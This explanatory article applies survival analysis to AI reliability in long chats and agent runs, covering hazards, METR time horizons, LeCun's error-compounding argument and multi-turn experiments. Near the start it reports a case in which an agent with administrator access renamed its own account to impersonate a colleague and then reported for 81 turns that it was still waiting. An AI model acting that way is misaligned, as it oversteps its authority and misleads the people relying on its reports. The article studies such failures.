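# Does an AI model's risk of failure stay constant or depend on what came before? Evidence from long conversations and agent runs

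## Hazards, survival curves and two ways a long run can fail

A large language model is an AI system that takes in text, called the context, and produces a continuation. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use a model of this kind to converse with a user. An agent connects the model to tools, such as a web browser or command line, so that it can work through a task by acting, looking at the result and acting again. In both settings the context grows during a run because the software adds each reply and tool result to it, so a wrong answer in the third reply is usually still part of the input for the thirtieth.

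Long runs fail more often than short ones, for at least two possible reasons. The model may have the same small chance of going wrong at every point, so a long run is riskier only because it has more points at which to fail. Or the chance may depend on what happened earlier in the run, such as a mistake, a false assumption or a change in how the assistant behaves. Risk might also fall as a run settles down. Constant and rising risk can produce the same share of successful runs but call for different remedies. Restarting a conversation may be the best thing a user can do if risk has built up, but it achieves nothing if risk is constant.

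The terms for this kind of question come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event happens and how the risk of it changes over that time. The field developed from the study of patients' deaths and machine breakdowns.

### Turns, steps and trajectories

A turn is a user message and the model's reply. A step is one action by an agent, such as a tool call, and its result. A trajectory is the whole sequence of turns or steps in one run, including everything the model saw and did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's trajectory as an alternating series of states, actions and observations (x_0, a_0, o_1, x_1, ..., x_T). The state covers both the agent and its surroundings, and the agent observes only part of it.

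They also borrow three terms from engineering. A fault is a candidate cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the state, and a failure is a violation of the task's requirements. One of their cases shows how long the gap between them can be. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, and the agent had not copied the repository.

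This run failed at the renaming if the event of interest is an action outside the agent's authority, at the misdirected message if it is the first mistake in carrying out the request, and at the very end if it is the missing server. A hazard is always defined for a particular event, so studies that choose different events can report different hazards for the same trajectories.

Length also depends on what is counted. The run had 98 agent actions but made only two changes to outside systems, the renamed account and the stray message, and those two did the damage. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single step count defines a long task. They add that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so some runs are long because they went wrong. A plot of failure against the number of steps an agent actually took will therefore partly reflect failures making runs longer.

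### Hazard and survival

The hazard at a turn is the chance of failing at that turn, given no failure so far. The survival curve shows the share of runs that have not yet failed, plotted against turns, steps or task length. To survive ten turns a run has to get through the first, then the second, and so on, so the two quantities fit together by multiplication:

S(n) = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_n)

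Here h_t is the hazard at turn t and S(n) is the share of runs that survive n turns. The formula holds whatever makes the hazard change, as long as each h_t is averaged over only the runs still going at turn t.

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied survival analysis to conversations. The study took questions that a model had answered correctly, then followed each with up to eight messages designed to talk the model out of its answer, for example by appealing to an expert or to what everyone else thinks. The event was the first wrong answer. The nine models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and none is a leading model today. A conversation still correct after the eighth challenge counts as censored, meaning we know only that its failure time lies beyond turn eight. Survival methods still include such conversations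 in the calculation for the turns that were observed. But because observation stopped at turn eight, these data could not reveal a risk that appears only at turn fifty.

The simplest case is a memoryless hazard, one that stays the same at every turn whatever has happened before. Every factor in the product is then equal, and the formula shrinks to

S(n) = (1 − h)^n

If h stays at 0.001, a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure per turn, the chance of having failed is about 1% after 10 turns, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. Half of all runs have failed by turn 693. A run that has completed 999 turns without failing still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on the next turn, the same as on its first.

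People often confuse these two quantities. Longer conversations have a higher chance of failing at some point under almost any account, even if the model is as reliable at turn 1,000 as at turn 1. The claim that the model gets worse as the conversation goes on is about the next turn, so evidence for it has to come from the hazard. A falling survival curve doesn't support that claim, since survival curves never rise.

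### When the history matters

A path-dependent hazard, written h_t(history), depends on everything in the trajectory before turn t as well as on the current request. Li and colleagues define their hazard this way, as the chance of a first wrong answer at turn t, given that there has been none so far and given the measured features of the dialogue up to that point.

A hazard can also change with the turn number alone. Suppose that models handle long inputs less well than short ones. The hazard would then be higher at turn 40 than at turn 4, but by the same amount in every conversation with turns of similar size, whether the earlier replies were right or wrong. Comparing runs at the same turn, with the same next request but different histories, can tell the cases apart. If their failure rates agree, the turn number is enough to predict the hazard. If runs with a mistake in their context fail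 more often than clean runs of the same length, the content of the history also matters. A plot of average hazard against turn number cannot separate the two cases, because runs that contain a mistake also become more common at later turns.

The first-error hazard is also easily confused with the per-step error rate. The first-error hazard is the chance that a run makes its first mistake at the next step, given that all earlier steps were right. The per-step error rate is the share of all runs that get a given step wrong, including runs that have already made mistakes. The two are equal at the first step but can diverge widely later. For example, suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake, and errs on 20% of steps after that. Its first-error hazard stays at 1%, but its per-step error rate rises from 1% at step 1 to about 8% at step 50 and about 13% at step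 100, because a growing share of runs have already made a mistake.

This agent becomes less reliable only after a first mistake, so it would be wrong to conclude from the rising line that length itself raises the risk, or from the flat line that earlier events have no effect. The first-error hazard is the only number that matters when a single mistake ruins the whole task, but it leaves out most of what decides the result when the agent can correct its mistakes and continue.

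### A run that is either clean or polluted

The following example shows how a process that depends strongly on its past can appear not to depend on it at all. Suppose a conversation is always either clean or polluted, where polluted means that the context contains an error, a false assumption or misleading material that the model goes on to use. In a clean conversation, each turn has a 0.001 chance of failure, a 0.01 chance of polluting the context and a 0.989 chance of leaving it clean. In a polluted conversation, each turn has a 0.05 chance of failure, and the pollution never goes away. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

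Suppose 100,000 conversations start clean. At the first turn, 100 fail, 1,000 become polluted and 98,900 stay clean, so the hazard is 0.1%. At the second turn, about 99 of the clean conversations and 50 of the polluted ones fail. That makes 149 failures among 99,900 conversations, or about 0.15%. The risk within each group stayed the same, but the overall hazard rose by about half because about 1% of the surviving conversations were now polluted.

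The average hazard at the next turn is 0.001 + 0.049 × q, where q is the polluted share of the surviving conversations. Tracking the two groups from turn to turn gives the whole curve.

| Turn | Conversations still going | Polluted share of those | Average hazard at this turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 1.0% | 0.15% |
| 11 | 97.1% | 7.8% | 0.48% |
| 26 | 88.2% | 14.0% | 0.79% |
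| 51 | 70.3% | 18.2% | 0.99% |
| 101 | 41.4% | 20.1% | 1.09% |
| 201 | 13.8% | 20.4% | 1.10% |

The average hazard rises elevenfold, mostly in the first fifty turns, and then levels off. It levels off even though pollution is permanent and clean conversations keep becoming polluted, because polluted conversations fail quickly and drop out of the count. The polluted share settles at one polluted conversation for every 3.9 clean ones. From then on, the clean group shrinks by 1.1% a turn (0.1% to failure and 1% to pollution). The polluted group loses 5% to failure and gains 3.9% from newly polluted conversations, so it also shrinks by 1.1%. Because both groups shrink at the same rate, the polluted share and the average hazard stay constant.

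The survival curve is exactly S(n) = 1.256 × 0.989^n − 0.256 × 0.95^n, apart from rounding in the coefficients. The 0.95^n term shrinks quickly, leaving a constant times 0.989^n, which is the curve of a memoryless process with a hazard of 1.1%. If a company's records began only at turn 101, 33.2% of the conversations that had not yet failed would survive another hundred turns. A memoryless process with a 1.1% hazard would give 33.1%, a difference too small to detect with any realistic amount of data on success and failure.

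The 1.1% hazard in the example is an average that no single conversation has. About four in five conversations have a hazard of 0.1%, and the rest, which are polluted, have a hazard of 5%. Starting afresh would cut a polluted conversation's risk by 98%, but it would not help a clean conversation or any conversation in the memoryless process that looks the same from outside. A warning system that detected pollution would be useful here, but not in the memoryless process, which has no pollution to detect.

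Survival at early turns shows that the example's hazard is not constant. A constant hazard of 0.88% would match the example's 41.4% survival at 100 turns, but it would predict 91.6% at 10 turns, where the example has 97.1%. Assuming a constant hazard can also mislead a tester who runs only ten-turn conversations. If 97.1% of them succeeded, the tester would expect about 75% to survive 100 turns, rather than 41.4%. The choice between the accounts therefore affects how a tester should divide a budget between many short runs and fewer long ones.

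In the example, failures also usually come well after their cause. A clean conversation either becomes polluted or fails outright, and pollution is ten times as likely. So ten out of eleven failures happen in a polluted context, on average twenty turns after the pollution began. An investigator who examined only the failing turn would usually miss the cause.

The process is still "memoryless" in one sense, because once the conversation's current state is known, its earlier history adds nothing to the prediction. A conversation polluted at turn 5 and another polluted at turn 95 have the same prospects at turn 100. Whether a real model's history can be reduced to one fact about the present is an open question, and the answer determines how hard it would be to build a useful monitor.

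### What recovery would change

The example leaves out recovery, which means noticing and undoing an error before it causes the run to fail. An agent may run its tests, see that they fail and repair the code it broke earlier. A user may also point out a misunderstanding before anything depends on it. In either case, a polluted run becomes clean again.

Adding recovery makes the most difference to polluted runs. Without it, every polluted run fails if it goes on long enough. With it, a polluted run may recover before it fails. If the run has a one-in-ten chance of recovering at each turn and a one-in-twenty chance of failing, it recovers first two times out of three. Its hazard jumps from 0.1% to 5% when the mistake enters and drops back when the mistake is gone, so an individual run's risk can fall as well as rise.

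With those figures, the average curve also levels off, reaching a hazard near 0.4% within about 25 turns, compared with 1.1% in the original example. About 67% of conversations survive 100 turns, up from 41%, even though the model gets into trouble as often as before and is as likely to fail on each turn it spends there. If nearly every error were corrected on the next turn, the hazard would barely rise above its starting level, and assuming constant risk would be nearly accurate in practice.

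An agent that seldom makes mistakes and one that makes many but repairs them can therefore have the same success rate. Counting only first errors would favour the careful agent and miss the other's repairs. Li and colleagues, for example, stop measuring at the first wrong answer, so a model gets no credit for correcting itself a turn later.

### The time horizon

Much of the evidence on long agent tasks is reported as time horizons, which look like survival times but measure task length in human time. An agent's time horizon, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the agent completes at a stated rate, usually half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks, and the typical time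 of their successful attempts becomes the length of each task. The agent attempts each task six times independently. METR then fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped line, to the agent's success rate against human time, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Using a stricter 80% threshold gives a shorter horizon.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models are rapidly improving at abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. In May, METR had warned that time-horizon readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the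 old ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. The original plot had shown the time horizon of leading models doubling every four months. Models remain weaker where success is a matter of judgment. For example, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

METR's time horizon trend is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks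 of 2 and 30 minutes, then increases steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person ten hours, not to how long an agent can keep working. The agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. Tasks at a model's horizon length also do not each have a 50% chance of success. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that could not simply be divided among several people, so a thousand one-hour problems in a row do not count as a thousand-hour task.

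The horizon curve compares different tasks, whereas a survival curve in the strict sense follows the same runs over time. The ten-hour tasks on the horizon curve are not the same as the one-hour tasks and are probably harder. Unobserved differences in difficulty between tasks (called frailty in survival analysis) can change the curve's shape regardless of what happens within a run. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve alone cannot establish whether the hazard rises within a task. We can still calculate a hazard from the curve if we assume that every minute of human work carries the same risk. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life.

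## The view that every step carries the same risk

The simplest explanation for long runs failing more often is that every step carries the same risk, so more steps mean more chances to fail. A single number describes that risk, so anyone who argues that risk builds up during a run has to show that this explanation is wrong.

### LeCun's argument about tokens

The best-known version of this view concerns single answers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented it in his slides for a March 2023 debate at New York University, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

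A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The possible sequences of tokens form a branching tree, and only some of its branches are correct answers. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposes that every token has a probability e of leaving those branches. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

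P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, an answer is more likely to be wrong than right by the 69th token, and only about one 1,000-token answer in 23,000 is correct. Training can make e smaller but not zero, and LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on his slide.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions three assumptions behind it: that the error rate is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that the model cannot undo them. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The argument doesn't need full independence, though. If the chance of an error at each token, given none before it, is constant, then the chance of an error-free answer falls exponentially with length, whatever happens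 after the first mistake.

Fridman asked whether models might be pulled back towards the truth, since most of their training text is presumably true. LeCun replied that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the rest are too varied to cover. That is a reason to expect more errors on unusual questions, but not to expect the same error rate at the thousandth token of an answer as at the first.

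The sharpest objection was to the assumption that models cannot undo errors. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, an online discussion from 2023, one commenter pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can write a wrong answer and then correct it. Another defended a version of LeCun's argument, saying that a model that learns by imitating text needs examples of people recovering from mistakes, and some kinds of text contain few of them. On this view, a model's grammar should stay sound indefinitely, because the internet is full of small errors followed by correct sentences, but scientific papers should be harder, because they leave out most of the researchers' thinking. That defence is weaker now that developers also train models by rewarding correct results, which gives the models practice in continuing from their own mistakes.

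Whether self-correction refutes the formula depends on what counts as an error. If an answer that corrects itself counts as correct, a slip that the model later repairs is not an error, and e is the chance of making a mistake that the model will not repair. The formula can still hold with this smaller e if e stays constant.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the idea that all tokens are equally risky. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. Their model has k "key" tokens with a substantial error rate, while the other n − k tokens are nearly always right:

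P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Suppose that key tokens go wrong 1% of the time and the others never do. A 1,000-token answer with 90 key tokens is then correct 40% of the time. If every token had a 1% risk, the answer would be correct once in 23,000 attempts. The chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length if key tokens remain 9% of the text. The decline is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark. Without that hypothesis, the model still has a constant risk, but per key token rather than per token.

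### Ord's half-life for AI agents

In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to whole tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He used METR's original time-horizon data, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Of the 170 tasks, 66 take a person at most 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 are software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine learning research tasks that take eight hours each. Agents attempted each task about eight times. The best model in Ord's analysis was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

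Ord proposed that every minute of human work carries the same risk. An agent's success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t / T50)

where T50 is the 50% horizon, or half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is how an agent can have a horizon of one day but not two, even if the second day's work is no harder than the first.

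The model is based on the idea that a task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed. If the subtasks are equally long and have the same independent chance of failure, the success rate falls exponentially with the length of the chain. The subtasks can also differ in length, as long as the risk depends only on the total time a human would need. A 60-minute task is then as risky as six 10-minute tasks, or as one 20-minute task and forty 1-minute tasks.

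Success rates can also fall exponentially with task length when an agent's failures aren't random. Suppose an agent can always do some subtasks and never do others, and the impossible ones are scattered at random among the tasks. Longer tasks are more likely to contain an impossible subtask, which produces the exponential decline across many tasks even though repeating any one task always gives the same result. Something like this may partly explain METR's curves, since GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of tasks near its horizon. To that extent, the constant hazard describes how difficulties are spread across tasks, not how an agent's risk changes during a run.

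Ord fitted exponential curves to the results of six agents. These curves fit some agents better than METR's logistic curves did and others worse, and were about as good overall. He preferred the exponential because it is simpler, with one adjustable number instead of two. But he had not made a formal statistical comparison, and he described the evidence as "merely suggestive" of a roughly constant hazard.

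He also warned that the result might not apply to other kinds of task, since METR's tasks all had automatic scoring, involved no other agents and placed few limits on resources. Some tasks may also be riskier per minute than others, and averaging them together would make the hazard appear to fall with length even if it were constant within every task. Measuring risk in human minutes is also a problem. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so the added minutes cannot carry as much risk as the model implies.

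Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found signs of improvement. Repeating an action that had already failed was the main problem in 12 of 31 failures by a late 2023 version of GPT-4, but in only 2 of 32 by o1, a later reasoning model. These observations are compatible with a constant hazard if the hazard is the risk of making a mistake that the agent fails to repair.

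The people in METR's study succeeded at long tasks more often than a constant hazard would predict. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half. A constant hazard would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the average might combine people of different ability. In 2026 he also changed his mind about the agents and, Zhao reports, concluded that their hazard probably declines during a task.

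### Horizons at different levels of reliability

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the number of steps an agent can complete at a chosen success rate. If every step succeeds with probability p and the agent cannot correct mistakes, the chance of completing H steps is p^H. Setting this equal to the required success rate s and taking logarithms gives

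H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Because p is fixed for a given agent, the formula also gives the ratio between its horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. This is about a third because three tasks with an 80% chance each have a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, chance of all succeeding. The last column below gives Ord's estimates of how long each horizon would take to reach the current 50% horizon, assuming that horizons double every seven months.

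| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon if the 50% horizon is 59 minutes | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 19 minutes | about 1 year |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 9 minutes | about 2 years |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 51 seconds | about 4 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 5 seconds | about 6 years |

If horizons double every four months, the 99% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in about two years. But an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than nine minutes.

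METR's first estimate of the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. Ord considered this close enough to the third that a constant hazard predicts, given the noise in the data. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that in March 2026 METR put the two horizons at about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio slightly above a third. But Kwa and colleagues report that 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Agents therefore fail more on short tasks, relative to long ones, than a constant hazard predicts. A falling hazard or a mixture of tasks with different risks per minute could produce this pattern.

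METR's 50% and 80% horizons were also growing at almost the same rate, doubling every 212 and 213 days respectively. A constant hazard that halved every seven months would explain this, but so would many other hazard curves. In the online version of the essay, Ord points out that halving the hazard at every point in a task doubles all the horizons, whatever the curve's shape.

### Why small gains in accuracy matter

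The same formula shows how the horizon changes as an agent becomes more accurate. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right (p = 0.99) and s is 0.5, H is 68.97. The agent has a 50.5% chance of completing 68 steps and a 49.98% chance of completing 69.

For an accurate agent, the 50% horizon is approximately 0.693 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% removes nine errors in ten and extends the horizon from 69 steps to 693. The same small gain extends the horizon more when accuracy is already high. An extra tenth of a percentage point adds less than a tenth of a step at 90% accuracy, about eight steps at 99% and about 347 at 99.8%.

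Scores on short questions can therefore appear to level off while the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling. LeCun used this arithmetic to argue that long outputs were hopeless, but it also means modest improvements in accuracy can make much longer outputs feasible. Sinha and colleagues assume constant accuracy only for this calculation. In their experiments, models became less accurate as the task went on.

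### The exponential curve on newer models

In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) tested the exponential model on a different kind of task. Project Euler is a website of problems that take both mathematics and programming to solve. The data covered 50 problems and 3,840 attempts by models released up to spring 2026, so today's leading models are not included. Holmes and Schmitt based the human time for each problem on its five fastest recorded solutions, sorted the problems by that time into six groups, and fitted an exponential curve to each model's average success rates.

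Across 22 model configurations, the median R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) was 0.92. GPT-5.4 had an R² of 0.994 and a half-life of about four hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro's half-life was about seven minutes. The curve fitted GPT-5.1 (0.47) and GPT-5 (0.65) much less well, and Holmes and Schmitt could not explain why. Six points are few for judging the shape of a curve, and they had to leave out any group in which a model solved nothing. The estimate of GPT-5.4's half-life ranged from 3.8 to 5 hours, depending on the number of groups used.

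The good fits are surprising because the theory attributes failures to long chains of subtasks, while a Project Euler problem usually depends on one mathematical insight. Once the solver has it, little can go wrong. If success falls exponentially even on these problems, an exponential curve is weak evidence for the theory. The curve does describe agents' step-by-step work fairly often, though. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), it fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

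### Longer conversations have more chances to fail

The same arithmetic applies to conversations. Suppose that 2% of ten-turn chats contain an unsafe reply. A hundred-turn chat has ten times as many turns, so if the risk per turn is constant, 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%, of hundred-turn chats will contain one. Constant risk can therefore produce a ninefold increase even if the model's safeguards don't weaken during the chat. Similarly, people who try to provoke an unsafe reply are more likely to get one if they make more attempts, even if no attempt makes the next one easier.

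Evidence that a model's safety declines over time has to include a failure rate higher than a constant risk per step would produce. A rate of 30% in the hundred-turn chats would be high enough, but the cause might be that people make riskier requests in long chats rather than a change in the model.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 agent runs by ten models and concludes that reliability falls faster than constant risk predicts. One of the models, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks. Long tasks were about four times as long, so constant risk predicts a completion rate of 0.758^4, or 33%, but the model completed only 22.2%. The ten models together averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, which is well above the 34% (0.763^4) that constant risk would predict if they were all equally reliable. That doesn't show that risk fell, because differences in reliability between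 models raise the expected average, so the comparison has to be made separately for each model.

Conversations also differ in risk, which can make the simple baseline too high. Suppose that all the risk is in one chat in ten, perhaps because only those users ask about anything dangerous. If 2% of all ten-turn chats fail, then 20% of the risky ones do. If their hazard stays constant, 89% of the risky chats will have failed by turn 100, which is 8.9% of all chats. An observed rate of 18.3% would match the simple baseline, but only 10% of chats were risky at the start, so some of the others must have become risky later.

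## The view that failures grow out of what has accumulated

If the hazard is constant, earlier events in a run don't affect the risk of failure. The rival view is that an agent or assistant becomes more likely to fail because of what has already happened, such as a mistake in an earlier reply, a wrong guess about what the user wants or a gradual move away from the model's trained character (persona drift). The mathematical case for this view is older than chatbots and comes from research on teaching machines by example.

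### Learning by copying an expert

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. A program learning to steer a car, for example, trains on camera images paired with the expert's steering. Nearly all of those images show a car in the middle of the road. When the program drives, a small mistake may take the car towards the edge, where the view is unlike most of its training images and another mistake is more likely.

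Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that if a program imitating an expert makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be Tε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the theorem.

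The square appears because a longer run has more chances for a first mistake and more steps left for that mistake to affect. If ε is 0.001 and the program gets every step wrong after its first mistake, it makes an average of 0.055 mistakes over 10 steps and 4.9 over 100, or 89 times as many in a run ten times as long. The growth eventually slows because mistakes can't outnumber steps, and the average over 1,000 steps is 368.

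In this example, the chance of a mistake, given none so far, is 0.1% at every step. The theorem is about what happens after the first mistake, so it doesn't conflict with constant risk on tasks that a single mistake ruins.

Ross and Bagnell's T²ε bound is also a worst case. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the program errs with probability ε in the situations its own driving leads to, the total extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, which grows only linearly with T. An expert can usually bring a car back to the middle of the road within a few steps, so u is small. With u = 5 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost over 100 steps is at most 0.5, compared with 10 under the T²ε bound. It is hard to get ε that low in situations the expert never visits. Their method, DAgger, lets the program drive,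 asks the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, and retrains it with the answers added to its training data.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, narrowed the claim further. They studied programs trained with logarithmic loss, which penalises a program for giving low probability to what the expert did, and which is also how language models learn from text. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the program applies one set of rules throughout. The program then needs the same number of demonstrations to keep its chance of departing from the expert below 1% per run, however long the runs are. Even if every departure ruined a whole run, the expected number of mistakes would be at most 1% of the steps, so it would grow no faster than linearly with the length of the run.

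That result assumes that the program can match the expert exactly. Quadratic growth can return when the expert's choices are partly random, as a human writer's are. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the imitation worse. Length also made little difference in a small test of language generation, though those results were less clear-cut.

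### Continuing a text that already contains mistakes

A language model's first stage of training is a form of imitation. It predicts each token of human-written text from the correct tokens before it, but in use the earlier tokens include its own. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program learns to predict the next output from the correct previous one, with error rate ε, and then has to work from its own outputs. The expected number of mistakes over T outputs is

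T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

With ε at 1%, the formula gives 0.5 mistakes over 10 outputs and 29 over 100. A program that always received the correct previous output would make 0.1 and 1 mistakes, respectively. The formula matches a chain of two-way choices in which one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip reverses it, so the error rate climbs towards 50%.

An early mistake can also make later ones more likely even when the context still resembles the model's training data. If the first three answers on a web page of quiz solutions are wrong, the fourth is more likely to be wrong too. A model that predicts text accurately should therefore give a wrong fourth answer a higher probability than it would after three right ones. This would produce self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

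The two mechanisms call for different remedies. Training a model to continue from its own mistakes should help if it fails because it is in a situation it rarely saw in training. If the model is instead imitating the bad text in its context, someone may need to remove the mistakes. Developers also train chat models to give good answers whatever text comes before, which should reduce this imitation, but experiments are needed to measure by how much.

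### Instructions that arrive a piece at a time

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a user reveals the details of a task gradually. They split complete instructions into pieces, which they call shards. In one arithmetic problem, a boy named Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the other facts in later turns, at most one per turn.

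GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, choosing which shard to reveal next and wording it to fit the conversation. The model under test was not told that more details were coming. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or no shards were left.

The study used 600 instructions from six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising about twenty documents with citations. It ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Average performance fell from about 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the sharded one. On average, models lost 39% of their original score on each task. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

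Splitting an instruction might lose information or make it harder to follow. As a control, Laban and colleagues gave the models all the pieces as a list in a single turn. The models scored 95.1% of what they had with the original wording, so the splitting explains little of the drop in performance.

The study ran each instruction ten times to separate loss of aptitude from loss of reliability. Aptitude is the 90th-percentile score, roughly the model's best case. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude was 16% lower in sharded conversations, but unreliability was 112% higher. On average, 50 points separated a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction.

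This split is weaker evidence for path dependence than it looks, because four of the six tasks were marked only right or wrong. On such a task, a model that succeeds in six of ten runs has a best case of 100 and a worst case of 0, whatever caused the four failures. Unreliability therefore rises almost automatically when the success rate drops.

A test with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, is more informative. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability on full instructions from 17.8 to 2.8. In sharded conversations, unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and it stayed at about 30 even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. Laban and colleagues' explanation is that a single different token in an early turn can send the rest of the conversation another way. (Models still vary slightly at temperature 0.)

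### Whether the earlier replies are to blame

Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose complete answers too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and then to rely on those answers when new facts arrived. A model that responds before it is told that Jay's snowballs melt will answer three hours, when the right answer is five. The models also wrote long replies, which leave more room for assumptions, and gave too much weight to the first and last turns of the conversation.

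If missing information were the only cause of the failures, restating everything at the end should prevent them. Laban and colleagues tried this on the four tasks with answers scored as right or wrong, and also tried repeating all the earlier shards at every turn.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one turn | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All shards listed, one turn | 84.4 | 90.9 |
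| One shard per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One shard per turn, repeating the earlier ones each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One shard per turn, then all of them restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final message in the last row contains the same information as the single-turn list, but the scores are 18 and 14 points lower. The main difference is the earlier conversation, so this is the study's best evidence that conversation history itself lowers scores. It also supports the advice to start a new chat with all the requirements in one message.

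However, the harm doesn't seem to grow with the number of turns. In a further test with the same two models, Laban and colleagues split each of 31 instructions into two to eight shards. The loss appeared with only two shards, and finer splitting made little difference. This suggests that the harm comes from an early mistake with lasting effects.

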